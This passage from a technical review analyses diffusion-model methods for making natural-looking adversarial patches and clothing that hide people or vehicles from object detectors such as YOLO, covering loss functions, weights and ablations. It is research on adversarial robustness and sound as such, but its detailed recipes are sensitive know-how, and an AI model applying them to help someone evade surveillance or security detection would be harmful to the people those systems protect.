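This agrees with the other experiments on where to intervene. Lin and colleagues settled on $0.4T$ to $0.6T$, and Dou and colleagues found that changing the latent at timestep 600 of 1,000 preserved a picture's meaning better than changing the starting noise. A latent halfway through diffusion already contains the picture's main layout, at about half its original strength, which makes the layout harder for the search to replace.

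The limit on $\delta$ controls how far the latent can move from there. Wang and colleagues tried several values and chose 0.5 as a compromise between success rate and similarity to the description. The limit resembles $\tau$ in NAP, except that it is centered on the latent of a chosen picture instead of on zero. It is not especially tight, because the numbers in a halfway latent have a standard deviation of about 1. Each can therefore move by half a standard deviation, and if all of them did, the change would be half as long as the latent itself. Training is also likely to reach the limit, since that takes fewer than 200 updates in one direction at BadPatch's learning rate of 0.003, and a full run has about 4,000.

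For their main results, Wang and colleagues also ran the whole procedure twice, using the first patch as the reference picture for the second run. The limit then applies to each run separately, so the final patch can end up further from the original picture than 0.5 suggests. They report what the second run gained and what it cost:

| Detector | Success rate, one run | Success rate, two runs | Similarity, one run | Similarity, two runs |
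|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3-tiny | 82.9% | 86.1% | 77.1% | 72.1% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 75.5% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 69.4% |
| YOLOv5s | 65.6% | 69.9% | 73.2% | 60.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 37.3% | 38.5% | 72.9% | 60.8% |

The second run raised the success rate by 1 to 4 points and lowered the similarity by 5 to 13. Against Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them, it raised success by 1.2 points and lowered similarity by 12.1. Someone who cares mainly about the patch's appearance would do better to stop after one run.

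## Keeping the patch close to the prompt: the two alignment losses

In PG-ECAP, Li and colleagues record how the diffusion model produces its first picture and penalise later pictures that depart from that record. They set no limit on how far the search can move the starting noise. The prompt alignment loss compares the new cross-attention maps with those from the first run, and the latent alignment loss compares the new finished latent with the one from the first run.

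### From prompt to patch

The method begins with an ordinary run of Stable Diffusion 2:

1. Write a prompt that describes the surroundings. The text encoder turns it into vectors $C$.
2. Draw the starting noise $z_T$ from a standard normal distribution.
3. Denoise it in seven DDIM steps with a guidance scale of 7.5. Store the finished latent, $z_0^{\text{initial}}$, and the cross-attention maps from every step.

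The search then repeats five steps:

1. Denoise the current $z_T$ in seven steps, collecting the new maps and the new finished latent $z_0$.
2. Decode $z_0$ into a patch.
3. Vary the patch at random, as in EOT, and paste it onto the people in the training photographs.
4. Run the detector and take its confidence that a person is present as the attack loss.
5. Add the two alignment losses and use the gradient of the total to update $z_T$.

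Li and colleagues use the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.005 and go through the 614 INRIA training photographs 100 times.

The quantity that the search minimises is

$$\min_{z_T}\;L=\alpha L_{\text{attack}}+\beta L_{\text{prompt}}+\gamma L_{\text{latent}}$$

with $\alpha=1$, $\beta=5$ and $\gamma=0.1$. At the first update the picture is still the first picture, so both alignment losses are zero and so are their gradients. The attack loss alone decides the direction of that update. The penalties then grow as the picture changes, until any further fall in the detector's score would cost as much in penalties as it gained.

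The weights determine how much drift a given fall in the detector's score can offset. The following bounds come from the formulas, not from Li and colleagues, and assume that each of the three losses lies between 0 and 1. At the start, the total equals the attack loss, which is at most 1. A later patch can have a lower total only if its prompt loss, which has a weight of 5, is below 0.2, so its maps must have an average cosine similarity above 0.8 with the first ones. The latent term never exceeds 0.1, so by itself it cannot block a change that lowers the detector's score by more than 0.1.

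### The prompt alignment loss

Let $A_{i,j}$ be the cross-attention map at denoising step $i$ and layer $j$. The prompt alignment loss is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the current maps and the first ones:

$$L_{\text{prompt}}=1-\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{A_{i,j}\cdot A_{i,j}^{\text{initial}}}{\|A_{i,j}\|\,\|A_{i,j}^{\text{initial}}\|}$$

$N$ is the number of steps and $M$ is the number of cross-attention layers. Stable Diffusion's denoiser has 16 of these layers, so seven steps produce 112 maps. The formula treats each map as one long list of numbers. Attention weights are never negative, so the similarity lies between 0 and 1.

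Li and colleagues justify the loss by arguing that a change in the latent can alter the prompt's influence only through the cross-attention map. Each cross-attention layer multiplies its map by the values $V$, which are the same at every step because the prompt and the network's weights are fixed.

The argument holds for the cross-attention layers, but the denoiser also has convolutions and self-attention layers, which relate parts of the latent to one another without using the prompt. A change to the starting noise also passes through these layers, so the picture can change even if every cross-attention map stays the same.

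A small example shows what the loss costs. Suppose that one position in the latent first gives three words of the prompt the weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and that after some updates the weights are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The cosine similarity is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.7+0.3\times0.2+0.2\times0.1}{\sqrt{0.38}\,\sqrt{0.54}}=\frac{0.43}{0.453}=0.949$$

The loss is 0.051, or 0.25 after multiplying by the weight of 5. If all 112 maps changed by this much, the total would fall only if the detector's score dropped by more than 0.25, for example from 0.90 to below 0.65.

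In real maps, unlike in this example, most of the attention usually goes to a marker that Stable Diffusion puts at the start of every prompt. Suppose a position gives the marker 0.90 and two words 0.07 and 0.03, and the search swaps the two words' weights. The similarity is still 0.998, and the weighted loss is only 0.01. Without the marker, the two words' shares would go from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.3, 0.7), for a weighted loss of 1.38. The published formula uses whole maps, marker included. If the implementation does too, the attention to words such as "leaf-like" and "green" could change a good deal while adding very little to the loss.

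The prompt loss also can't be used with BadPatch's memory-saving approximation, which leaves the denoiser out of the gradient. The maps exist only inside the denoiser, so the prompt loss would have no gradient. The latent loss would still work because it needs only the finished latent.

### What attention maps hold in place

The idea of preserving a picture through its cross-attention maps comes from image editing. In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) wanted to change one word of a prompt without getting an entirely different picture. They generated a picture from the prompt "lemon cake", then generated other kinds of cake from the same starting noise while copying in the lemon cake's maps. The new cakes kept the original's layout. Without the copied maps, the same starting noise produced pictures with completely different structures.

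The maps can influence the image more than the words do. When Hertz and colleagues replaced "bicycle" with "car" in a prompt and copied the bicycle's maps at every step, the model drew a bicycle. Copying the maps only during the early steps let the model give the car its own shape, because those steps determine the composition.

Parmar, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Image-to-Image Translation*, replaced copying with a penalty. They observed that the original maps may not suit the edited text, and that a penalty keeps the new maps close while still allowing them to adapt. Their method first runs the model with the original text to get reference maps $M_t^{\text{ref}}$. During the edit, it shifts the latent at each step to reduce

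$$L_{\text{xa}}=\big\|M_t^{\text{edit}}-M_t^{\text{ref}}\big\|_2$$

The prompt alignment loss closely resembles this penalty, but it uses cosine similarity instead of distance. Its gradient also goes back through all the steps to the starting noise, whereas Parmar and colleagues correct each latent separately during the run.

These editing experiments suggest that the maps mainly control where things appear in a picture. That is useful for a picture of a dog, whose outline appears in the map for "dog", but probably less useful for "a picture full of leaf-like green colors". Every part of such a picture fits the words about equally well, so the weights should be similar everywhere, and rearranging the leaves would hardly change the maps. The search can then alter the arrangement of light and dark almost freely. This may help the attack without making the patch look less like foliage, but it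 also means the prompt loss does little to preserve the pattern the model first generated.

Li and colleagues also weight all seven steps equally. Given what Hertz and colleagues found about composition, the maps from the first few steps probably do more to preserve the layout than those from the last few.

### The latent alignment loss

The second penalty compares the finished latents:

$$L_{\text{latent}}=1-e^{-(z_0-z_0^{\text{initial}})^2}$$

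Li and colleagues reason that the first finished latent contains much of the prompt's meaning because it has interacted with the text at every denoising step. Staying close to it should therefore keep the patch faithful to the prompt. They report no measurements of how this loss behaves, so the analysis below is based on the formula.

If a single number in the latent is a distance $d$ from its initial value, its loss is $1-e^{-d^2}$. The gradient of this loss, $2d\,e^{-d^2}$, measures how hard the loss pulls the number back. An ordinary squared error, $d^2$, has the gradient $2d$.

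| Distance $d$ | Latent loss | Pull of the latent loss | Pull of a squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.0007 | 6.00 |

For small changes, the two penalties are nearly the same. The gradient of the latent loss peaks at $d=0.71$ and then shrinks, falling to about a twelfth of its maximum at $d=2$. Statisticians use the same curve, called the Welsch loss, to keep outliers from distorting a fit. This property is a drawback in a penalty meant to preserve a picture, because the values that have changed most get the least correction.

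The formula also gives a lower loss when the changes are concentrated. If a tenth of the numbers move by 3 and the rest stay where they are, the average loss is 0.10. If all the numbers move by 0.95 instead, the mean squared error is about the same, but the average loss is 0.59. The formula therefore favours a patch that keeps most of the first picture and changes a few areas drastically over one that changes a little everywhere. A person might notice small areas of severe distortion more than a slight shift in colour across the whole patch.

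### Turning many numbers into one penalty

The latent of a 512 × 512 picture has 16,384 numbers, but the loss must be a single number. The printed formula does not specify how to combine the latent's numbers, and the choice makes a large difference.

The most literal reading treats the square as the squared length of the whole difference, which adds up the squares before taking the exponential:

$$L_{\text{latent}}=1-\exp\!\Big(-\sum_{k=1}^{16384}d_k^2\Big)$$

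If every number moves by 0.01, the sum is 1.64 and the loss is already 0.81. At 0.02 the loss is 0.999. The pull is strongest when the whole change has a length of 0.71, around half a percent of a typical latent's length of about 128. One Adam update can move each number of the starting noise by 0.005, for a total length of 0.64. If the denoiser passed such changes on at about their original size, the pull would peak after the first update and almost vanish after the third. The loss would then add a constant 0.1 to the total for the rest of the search and have no effect on the patch.

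The loss has to use an average to work over a useful range. It can average the squares inside the exponential, or it can be computed for each number and the results averaged. Either way, the pull acts on changes of ordinary size. If a few numbers have moved a long way, averaging the squares first keeps pulling on them as long as the latent as a whole has changed little, whereas a separate exponential for each number has almost no pull on them.

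Summing the separate losses instead of averaging them would cause the opposite problem. With $\gamma=0.1$, an average change of only 0.025 per number would add a penalty equal to the largest possible attack loss, so the search could change the numbers very little.

Even with an average, a weight of 0.1 makes for a weak penalty. Suppose the first finished latent were replaced with that of a completely unrelated picture. If the numbers in both are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1, the squared difference averages 2. The weighted penalty is then about 0.086 if the squares are averaged before the exponential is taken, or 0.055 if the exponential is taken separately for each number. A drop of less than 0.1 in the detector's score would therefore offset the penalty for an entirely different picture. In practice, the prompt loss would probably discourage such a replacement long before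 the latent loss did.

Neither penalty applies directly to the starting noise, although natural pictures depend on that noise looking random. Parmar and colleagues had to deal with a similar problem when they inverted photographs, because the recovered noise was less random than it should have been and this made the pictures harder to edit. They added a penalty with two terms:

$$L_{\text{auto}}=L_{\text{pair}}+\lambda L_{\text{KL}}$$

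$L_{\text{pair}}$ penalises correlations between different places in the noise, and $L_{\text{KL}}$ penalises a mean other than 0 or a variance other than 1. $L_{\text{pair}}$ is computed at four sizes, from 64 × 64 down to 8 × 8, so that it also catches broad patterns. Forcing the mean and variance to be exactly 0 and 1 made the denoising diverge, so $L_{\text{KL}}$ is a softer penalty. PG-ECAP has no such term, so its alignment losses can respond to unusual starting noise only once the maps or the finished latent have changed.

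### The weight ablation

To choose the weights, Li and colleagues lowered $\beta$ and $\gamma$ together, made a patch against YOLOv5 at each setting, and tested it on the same detector. Lowering the weights made the attack much stronger and the patch less natural-looking, though still acceptable. Attack strength and appearance both levelled off at $(\beta,\gamma)=(10,\,0.25)$ and $(5,\,0.1)$, and they chose the latter.

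This is good evidence that the two losses together restrain the search, and that this restraint reduces attack strength. But the experiment cannot separate their effects, because the ratio of $\beta$ to $\gamma$ was 40 at one of these settings and 50 at the other, so both losses became weaker by a similar factor. The same results could have occurred if only one of the losses had any effect.

Li and colleagues also ran the search with neither loss, but they do not report a run with only the prompt loss or only the latent loss. The formulas suggest that the prompt loss would do better alone. The average similarity of the maps has to stay above 0.9 at $\beta=10$, and above 0.8 at $\beta=5$, for the total to fall below its starting value. The latent term can contribute at most 0.25 and 0.1 at those settings. These are only upper limits, though. The actual balance depends on how quickly the maps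 and the latent change during a search, which the formulas alone do not determine.

The comparison also relies on judging the patches' naturalness by eye, and shows one patch per setting. Hertz and colleagues point out that the same prompt can produce drastically different pictures from two different starting noises. Repeating each setting with several starting noises would show how much of the difference between patches comes from the weights and how much from the noise.

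### Forerunners in attacks on classifiers

Li and colleagues built on two attacks against image classifiers when they moved the search for a patch into the latent space of a diffusion model. Both attacks alter a whole photograph so that a classifier mislabels it, and both include a way to keep it recognisable.

One is DiffAttack, from Chen, Chen and colleagues, in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*. Alotaibi and Ahmed credit it as the first work to craft adversarial examples with a diffusion model. It inverts a photograph by 5 of the sampler's 20 steps and then changes the resulting latent over 30 updates. The loss has three parts:

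$$L=10\,L_{\text{attack}}+10000\,L_{\text{transfer}}+100\,L_{\text{structure}}$$

$L_{\text{transfer}}$ uses cross-attention maps for the opposite purpose to PG-ECAP. It averages the maps for the photographed object's name over the denoising steps and minimises the variance of the averaged map, which spreads the attention evenly over the picture. Chen and colleagues reason that a diffusion model can recognise objects, so a picture in which it no longer connects the word "pineapple" with the pineapple may also fool classifiers not used in the optimisation.

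DiffAttack and PG-ECAP can use the maps in opposite ways because their prompts describe different things. In DiffAttack, the prompt names the object that the classifier should fail to recognise, so preserving the link between the word and the object would work against the attack. In PG-ECAP, the prompt describes leaves but the detector should miss a person, so the patch can remain recognisable as leaves without helping the detector find the wearer.

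$L_{\text{structure}}$ is closer to an alignment loss. It keeps the self-attention maps $S_t$ near those of an unaltered copy of the latent:

$$L_{\text{structure}}=\big\|S_t-S_t^{\text{fix}}\big\|_2^2$$

Self-attention maps describe how strongly each part of the picture relates to every other part. Chen and colleagues found that these maps capture structure well, whereas cross-attention maps capture meaning. For a patch made of leaves, where every part fits the prompt, self-attention maps might preserve the pattern better than the maps that PG-ECAP uses.

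Their ablation adds the components one at a time, unlike the PG-ECAP ablation. They measured appearance with two metrics for which lower is better. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a set of altered pictures with a set of real ones, and LPIPS estimates how different an altered picture looks from its original.

| DiffAttack setting | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 10 inversion steps | 97.9 | 0.372 |
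| 5 inversion steps | 66.7 | 0.142 |
| 5 steps, with the self-attention loss | 63.5 | 0.131 |
| 5 steps, with the self-attention loss and a better initial reconstruction | 62.3 | 0.126 |

Halving the number of inversion steps improved LPIPS by 0.230, and adding the self-attention loss gained another 0.011. The point at which the search intervenes therefore mattered far more than the loss. PG-ECAP intervenes at the start of denoising, so its alignment losses have to prevent much more drift.

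In their ablation, adding the cross-attention loss strengthened the attack slightly, lowering other classifiers' average accuracy on the altered pictures from 66.5% to 65.4%. The controls on structure had a much larger effect on attack strength. For attacks optimised against the classifier VGG-19, removing these controls reduced the other classifiers' average accuracy from 38.2% to 25.5%, but raised LPIPS from 0.150 to 0.279. PG-ECAP has the same trade-off between a strong attack and a faithful picture, although nobody has measured it there with a comparable score.

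The other forerunner is the Adversarial Content Attack (ACA), which a different team presented: Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*. ACA changes the starting noise, as PG-ECAP does, and it penalises changes in the finished result:

$$\max_{\delta}\;L_{\text{ce}}-0.1\,L_{\text{mse}}(\bar z_0,z_0),\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le 0.1$$

$L_{\text{ce}}$ is the classifier's error, $\delta$ is the change to the starting noise, and $L_{\text{mse}}$ is the mean squared difference between the new result $\bar z_0$ and the original $z_0$. PG-ECAP's latent loss has the same purpose and the same weight, 0.1. But the pull from ACA's squared error gets stronger as the result moves away from $z_0$, and its averaging is explicit.

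ACA also caps the change to each number of the starting noise at 0.1. Each of its 10 updates moves a number by 0.04, so a number that always moves in the same direction reaches the cap on the third update. In PG-ECAP, a number could drift by several units over the full search. PG-ECAP may need some of this freedom, because a patch has to work on many people and under random changes of size and light, which usually takes a larger change than fooling a classifier on one photograph, as ACA does.

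Even with the limit and the squared error, ACA sometimes changed the subject of the photograph. Chen and colleagues suspect that the automatic captions they used as prompts described those photographs poorly. They also scored image quality with networks that rate a picture without comparing it to an original. On one of these scores, the altered pictures averaged 5.54 and the untouched photographs 5.15. A picture can score well for being attractive even if its content has changed, so these scores can't replace measuring how closely a patch matches its prompt or its first version.

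### Other ways to restrain the search

Later attacks on classifiers apply the restraint elsewhere. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) builds it into the diffusion model's weights. Before the attack, it trains a small set of added weights, called LoRA, so that the model reproduces the original picture even from disturbed starting noise. Like PG-ECAP, it measures similarity on the finished latent, but its attack stage starts with a model already trained to stay close to the original picture, so it doesn't have to balance every update against a penalty.

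*SCA* argues that balancing two objectives in this way makes the optimisation harder and limits the attack. The PG-ECAP ablation partly supports this, since higher penalties weakened the attack.

*A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) restrains the search by changing the latent near the end of denoising, when less of the picture can still change. It also omits the part of DiffAttack that is meant to disrupt the diffusion model's own recognition of objects, which makes it easier to combine with standard techniques for improving transfer. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) skips denoising. It optimises the latent that Stable Diffusion's decoder turns into pixels, averages over random transformations, and adds a soft penalty on changes to the pixels. A penalty on pixels is closer to what a person would see than one on latents. Both attacks start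 from an existing photograph whose content they need to preserve, whereas PG-ECAP has only the picture that the model happened to generate first.

### The first picture as the anchor

Both alignment losses compare the patch with the first picture the model generated from the prompt. The prompt alignment loss therefore does not measure whether the patch matches the prompt itself. It is zero at the start of every search, even if the first picture does not match the prompt, and it then penalises any move away from that picture. The latent loss also penalises a change to a different picture that fits the prompt equally well.

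A model such as CLIP, which compares pictures with text, could measure directly how well the patch matches the prompt, and would allow any picture that fits the words. But CLIP is a neural network, so the search might find a patch that scores well without looking like leaves to a person. Anchoring the patch to the first picture allows less variety, but that picture came from ordinary generation, with no detector involved.

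Nothing in the final objective, including the two alignment losses, compares the patch with a photograph of the place where someone will wear it. Li and colleagues first state their problem with a single "environmental consistency loss" that depends on the patch and the prompt, then replace it with the two alignment losses. The training photographs come from INRIA whatever the prompt describes, and their backgrounds affect only the detector's score. Details of a particular woodland, such as the colour of its leaves in October or the size of its patches of shade, can therefore influence the patch only through the prompt.

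## Choosing a prompt that describes the surroundings

The prompt is PG-ECAP's only source of information about a place, so how well the patch can match that place depends on how much information a text-to-image model can use from a short phrase. A designer can specify a subject (leaves), a style (a grid) and a rough colour (green), but has much less control over the exact shade.

The prompt also leaves the scale of the pattern unspecified. A model prompted for "leaf-like" colours may draw a few large leaves or hundreds of small ones, and their size on the shirt then depends on the printing. The light in a particular wood, or the proportion of bare earth to foliage, is hard to describe in words.

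### Colour names and colour codes

In *GenColorBench*, Butt, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) measured how well image generators follow instructions about colour. They wrote 44,464 prompts, such as "a red apple", covering more than 400 colours, and gave them to nine models. For each picture, a program isolated the object, found its dominant colour and compared it with the requested colour in CIELAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people see.

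The two best models, Sana and Stable Diffusion 3.5, got just under 50% of the named colours right. Accuracy was 8 to 20% lower for intermediate colours than for basic ones such as red or blue, and often below 35% for shades with names ending in "-ish". All the models produced too much black, grey and brown.

Colour codes work even worse. Six of the nine models scored below 10% on numeric colours, and the best reached 28%. *NumColor* (Butt, Hernández and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much the same team, explains why. The text encoder splits a code such as #FF5733 into the pieces "#", "FF", "57" and "33". None of these has a meaning as a colour, and the cross-attention maps link each one to an arbitrary part of the picture. *NumColor* replaces the pieces with a single vector, computed from 6,707 learned colour vectors, and makes numeric colours 4 to 9 times more accurate. However, it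 feeds that vector into a text encoder called T5, and PG-ECAP uses Stable Diffusion 2, which does not have T5.

Older models reliably produce few named colours. *Color Bind* (2025) started from the 140 named colours of web design and kept the 35 that Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 consistently produced. It is therefore possible to measure the average green in a photograph of a wood and still have no reliable way to ask for it in a prompt. A patch prompt is probably easier to follow than these tests suggest, because the colour can fill the whole picture and doesn't have to stay on one object. The first picture may still be the wrong green, and the alignment losses will then keep the patch close to that green.

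### The leaf, desert and ocean prompts

Li and colleagues describe the prompt as extracted from the environment, but in their experiments it is one short phrase for each kind of place. Besides the leaf prompt, they used "a picture of a desert grid style" for deserts and asked for "an ocean-like pattern" for the sea. All three prompts describe a pattern rather than a view. A prompt such as "a forest" would probably produce trunks, a path and some sky, and a landscape picture on someone's chest would stand out among real trees.

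YOLOv5's mAP50 was 91.5 on photographs without a patch. The desert and ocean patches lowered it to an average of 19.9, and the leaf patch lowered it to 16.0. A plain grey patch lowers it only to about 80, so covering part of the person accounts for roughly 12 of the 72 points lost with the desert and ocean patches, and the pattern accounts for the other 60.

The attack therefore does not depend on green leaves. There is less evidence that the patches suit a desert or a coast. Li and colleagues tested them on the usual INRIA photographs and judged the match between patch and prompt from one example of each. Detection results don't show whether a patch suits its surroundings either, since the leaf shirt worked about as well in a lobby as in a woodland.

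### Matching the colours of a drone image

A method for drone images brings the surroundings in more directly. Kong, Liang and Ren (2024), in *Environmental Matching Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection*, wanted to hide cars from a detector that sees them from above, with a patch on the roof that matches the ground. Their method is strict about colour and lenient about texture. Each round of the search has five steps:

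1. Take an initial patch, which can come from a photograph of the background or from Stable Diffusion.
2. Add a perturbation of the same size, which starts as all zeros.
3. Denoise the sum in 20 steps, with a prompt such as "desert, sand, camouflage" and a guidance scale of 6.5.
4. Adjust the patch's contrast and brightness to suit the scene, rotate it by up to 20 degrees either way, and paste it over 30% of each car's area.
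5. Run the detector and use the gradient to update the perturbation.

The words "desert" and "sand" in the prompt keep the patch's colours sandy. Kong and colleagues found that "camouflage" let the model vary the texture more within those colours. The denoiser then turns the perturbation into texture changes, which make the patch adversarial. Without the prompt, the search gradually became ordinary pixel optimisation.

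They made their patches on one set of drone photographs, Carpk, and tested them on another, DroneVehicle. The table gives results for two detectors, as a percentage of each detector's score on clean images. The colour difference is measured with CIEDE2000, a standard measure of how different two colours look. It compares the main colour of the final patch with that of the initial patch, which stands in for the surroundings.

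| Patch | YOLOv5l | YOLOv5x | Colour difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.4 | 11.6 | not given |
| Method of Thys and colleagues | 4.9 | 3.9 | 56.05 |
| The same, with the desert's main colour added | 9.9 | 7.6 | 7.10 |
| Environmental Matching Attack, desert | 5.5 | 5.1 | 6.60 |

The new patch is nearly as strong as the garish one and far closer to the desert in colour. But optimisation accounts for little of the effect. Covering a third of a small car with even a random patch removes almost nine tenths of the detector's score, so optimisation can affect only the last 11 points or so. The colour difference of 6.60 is also still visible. *GenColorBench* typically accepts a colour as correct only when the difference is below 5.

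For grassland, Kong and colleagues attacked two detectors trained on drone images, which they expected to be harder to fool. They relaxed the guidance scale and added "black" to the prompt to help the attack rather than to describe the grass. The colour difference for one of these patches was 13.12, about twice that of the desert patch, but the two figures are hard to compare because the location and detectors also changed.

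Kong and colleagues also put a patch two centimetres wide on a model car and photographed it on grass. The detector's mAP was 27.4 with their patch and 30.8 with the baseline. They attribute this small advantage to the colour match, although a test on one model car is weak evidence for that explanation.

### Taking the colours from photographs

All four members of another team also worked on PG-ECAP, and their method does without a prompt. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *CAPGen*, take photographs of the environment and sort all the pixels into three groups of similar colour with K-means clustering. The average of each group becomes one of the patch's base colours $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$. The search then decides only where each colour goes. It adjusts a matrix $m$ that holds, for every pixel $(i,j)$, a probability for each base colour, and the pixel's colour is

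$$t_{ij}=\sum_{k=1}^{3}c_k\,r_{ijk},\qquad r_{ijk}=\text{softmax}_k\!\left(\frac{\log m_{ijk}}{0.1}\right)=\frac{m_{ijk}^{10}}{\sum_{l}m_{ijl}^{10}}$$

Raising the probabilities to the tenth power gives each pixel almost entirely one colour. If a pixel's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first colour gets a weight of 0.994. The patch therefore stays within its palette however the search changes the matrix, so there is no need for an appearance penalty that would have to be balanced against the attack loss.

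Li, Liu and colleagues used the same representation to ask whether a patch's colours or its pattern does more to fool a detector. They chose three colours at random (a dark red, a bright green and a purple) and made several patches with them. For each of six detectors, they made patches against that detector and tested them on it, using the INRIA photographs:

| Patch | Average mAP50 |
|---|---|
| Plain grey | 81.84 |
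| The three colours in a random layout | 82.38 |
| The three colours in an optimised layout | 48.04 |
| A patch optimised with free colours, then recoloured | 22.92 |
| The same patch before recolouring | 19.58 |

Recolouring a strong patch with a random palette weakened it by only 3.34 points, and a second random palette weakened it by 6.50. The right colours in a random layout worked no better than grey. Li, Liu and colleagues conclude that pattern matters more than colour, and as a shortcut they propose optimising one strong patch and then recolouring it for each new place.

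They also cite the gap between 48.04 and 22.92 as evidence, but the gap arose because the search with a fixed palette missed a better pattern. Both patches have an optimised pattern in the same three colours, and the matrix can represent either one, so that search could in principle have found the recoloured pattern. It probably failed because of the tenth power. Once a pixel has settled on a colour, small changes in the matrix barely affect its weights, so the gradient that could move it to another colour is weak.

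The random palettes are also more vivid than most places. Three shades taken from a snowfield or a desert would be much more alike, which would make the pattern fainter. If all three were identical, the patch would be plain, and a plain patch leaves the detector's score above 80. Similarly, when Kong and colleagues added the desert's main colour to a finished patch, it lost most of its advantage over a random one. Li, Liu and colleagues made coats for a snowfield and for shrubbery, and both evaded YOLOv5s in the pictures they show, but the digital scores they report are for the vivid palettes.

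*AdvTiles* also starts from a fixed set of colours, and builds its camouflage from 76 small tiles. Each tile contains a few irregular patches of colour, and the search can shift them, change their relative areas, sharpen their borders or make the borders more wavy. A grid covers the clothing, and the search chooses one tile for each cell. To make that choice, it uses a "straight-through" version of the Gumbel-softmax: the rendered clothing contains only the chosen tile, while the gradient passes through the probabilities of all 76. The loss has four terms:

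$$L=L_{\text{det}}+0.5\,L_{\text{edge}}+0.5\,L_{\text{div}}+0.3\,L_{\text{seam}}$$

$L_{\text{det}}$ is the detector's confidence in the person. $L_{\text{edge}}$ favours neighbouring tiles whose borders fit together, $L_{\text{div}}$ penalises using only a few tiles, and $L_{\text{seam}}$ penalises jumps in colour where tiles meet. None of the terms compares the clothing with its background, so any match with a place comes from the palette. The method uses a diffusion model only to produce rainy, sunny, dusk and night versions of the background photographs.

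On YOLOv5, the tiles had a 97.5% success rate in digital tests, compared with 12.8% for random camouflage. This agrees with the conclusion that layout matters more than colour. A conventional patch repeated all over the clothing reached 97.2%, so the tiles' advantage over it is their appearance.

A prompt can specify subject matter, such as leaves or waves, and soft transitions between colours, but it controls the shade only loosely. Patches made from a palette have precise colours but look like military camouflage whatever the surroundings, because a palette can't specify subject matter.

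### What a fixed prompt costs

PG-ECAP searches among pictures of a single subject, such as leaves, so its options are limited if few of those pictures fool a given detector. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diff-NAT* that all earlier natural-looking patches have this problem, because someone chose the style, picture or subject before the search began. Their method lets the search change the subject as well.

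It begins with the prompt "A high quality image of a dog". The text encoder first looks up a vector for each word, called its embedding, and then processes the vectors together. Yan and colleagues turn the embedding of "dog", written $e$ here, into a variable and leave the other words alone. The search can then move $e$ to any point in the space, including points between words that correspond to no word at all. The attack loss $L$ is the highest-scoring-box loss that DM-NAP also uses, and the first update rule is ordinary gradient descent:

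$$e^{(i+1)}=e^{(i)}-\eta_1\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e^{(i)}}$$

The other variable is the starting noise $z_T$. Its rule keeps a running direction $g$, which adds each new gradient, scaled to length 1, to the earlier ones:

$$g_{i+1}=\mu\,g_i+\frac{\partial L/\partial z_T^{\,i}}{\big\|\partial L/\partial z_T^{\,i}\big\|}$$

$$z_T^{\,i+1}=\kappa\big(z_T^{\,i}-\eta_2\,\text{sign}(g_{i+1})\big)$$

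With $\mu=1$, earlier gradients keep their full weight. The sign function discards the size of each entry in $g$, so every noise value moves by $\eta_2=0.02$ per update. As printed, the formula uses $\kappa$ to clip the noise values themselves to between $-0.2$ and $0.2$. This would clip 84% of the values in ordinary random noise and give the denoiser an input unlike any in its training data. More likely, the limit applies to the change from the original noise, so a value that keeps moving in one direction would reach it after ten updates.

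The search alternates between the two rules, with 15 passes through the photographs for the word and 200 for the noise, and makes 630 passes in total. The patch starts as a dog and changes into other subjects, such as a bird.

To test the value of each part, Yan and colleagues made patches against YOLOv3 and measured its AP on the INRIA test photographs:

| What the search changed | Prompt | Picture size | AP |
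|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | Dog, at the start | 256 × 256 | 32.97 |
| Noise only | Dog | 256 × 256 | 56.53 |
| Noise only | Dog | 512 × 512 | 24.24 |
| Noise only | Astronaut riding a horse | 512 × 512 | 25.35 |
| Noise only | Cat on a sunlit windowsill | 512 × 512 | 53.88 |
| Noise only | Sunflower field under a blue sky | 512 × 512 | 60.11 |
| Word and noise | Dog, at the start | 256 × 256 | 22.87 |

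With the larger picture size, scores ranged from 24.24 to 60.11 across the four fixed prompts. Yan and colleagues conclude that a prompt chosen by hand may be far from anything that fools the detector. This is plausible, but there is only one patch for each prompt, and different starting noise might have changed the prompts' ranking.

The best score, 22.87, is only slightly better than the fixed dog prompt's 24.24, but it came from a 256 × 256 patch, while the dog prompt's patch was 512 × 512. At 256 × 256, freeing the word lowered the score by 34 points, from 56.53 to 22.87. With the word fixed, the larger size alone lowered it by 32 points. Yan and colleagues attribute that to Stable Diffusion working better at 512 × 512, and the larger latent also gives the search four times as many numbers to adjust. The ablation doesn't include the full method at 512 × 512, so it can't show whether freeing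 the word still helps much at that size.

At the smaller size, changing the word's embedding alone was far more effective than changing the noise alone. The embedding is a single vector, but it influences every part of the picture through cross-attention. It also has an advantage because $\kappa$ restricts the noise but not the embedding.

Of the four prompts, the sunflower field comes closest to describing surroundings, and it produced the weakest patch. But scenery isn't necessarily a poor subject, since PG-ECAP's leaf patch reduced YOLOv3's score to 35.12, although with a different version of Stable Diffusion and different settings.

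### Control over what the patch shows

No term in Diff-NAT's loss depends on the original prompt, so the search can move away from what the prompt describes. This strengthens the attack but makes the method unsuitable for matching a patch to its surroundings. The search that starts from a dog ends with a bird, and one that started from leaves could do the same. People may still find the result natural because it comes from a diffusion model, but whether it fits the environment depends on what it shows, which is determined by the detector's gradient.

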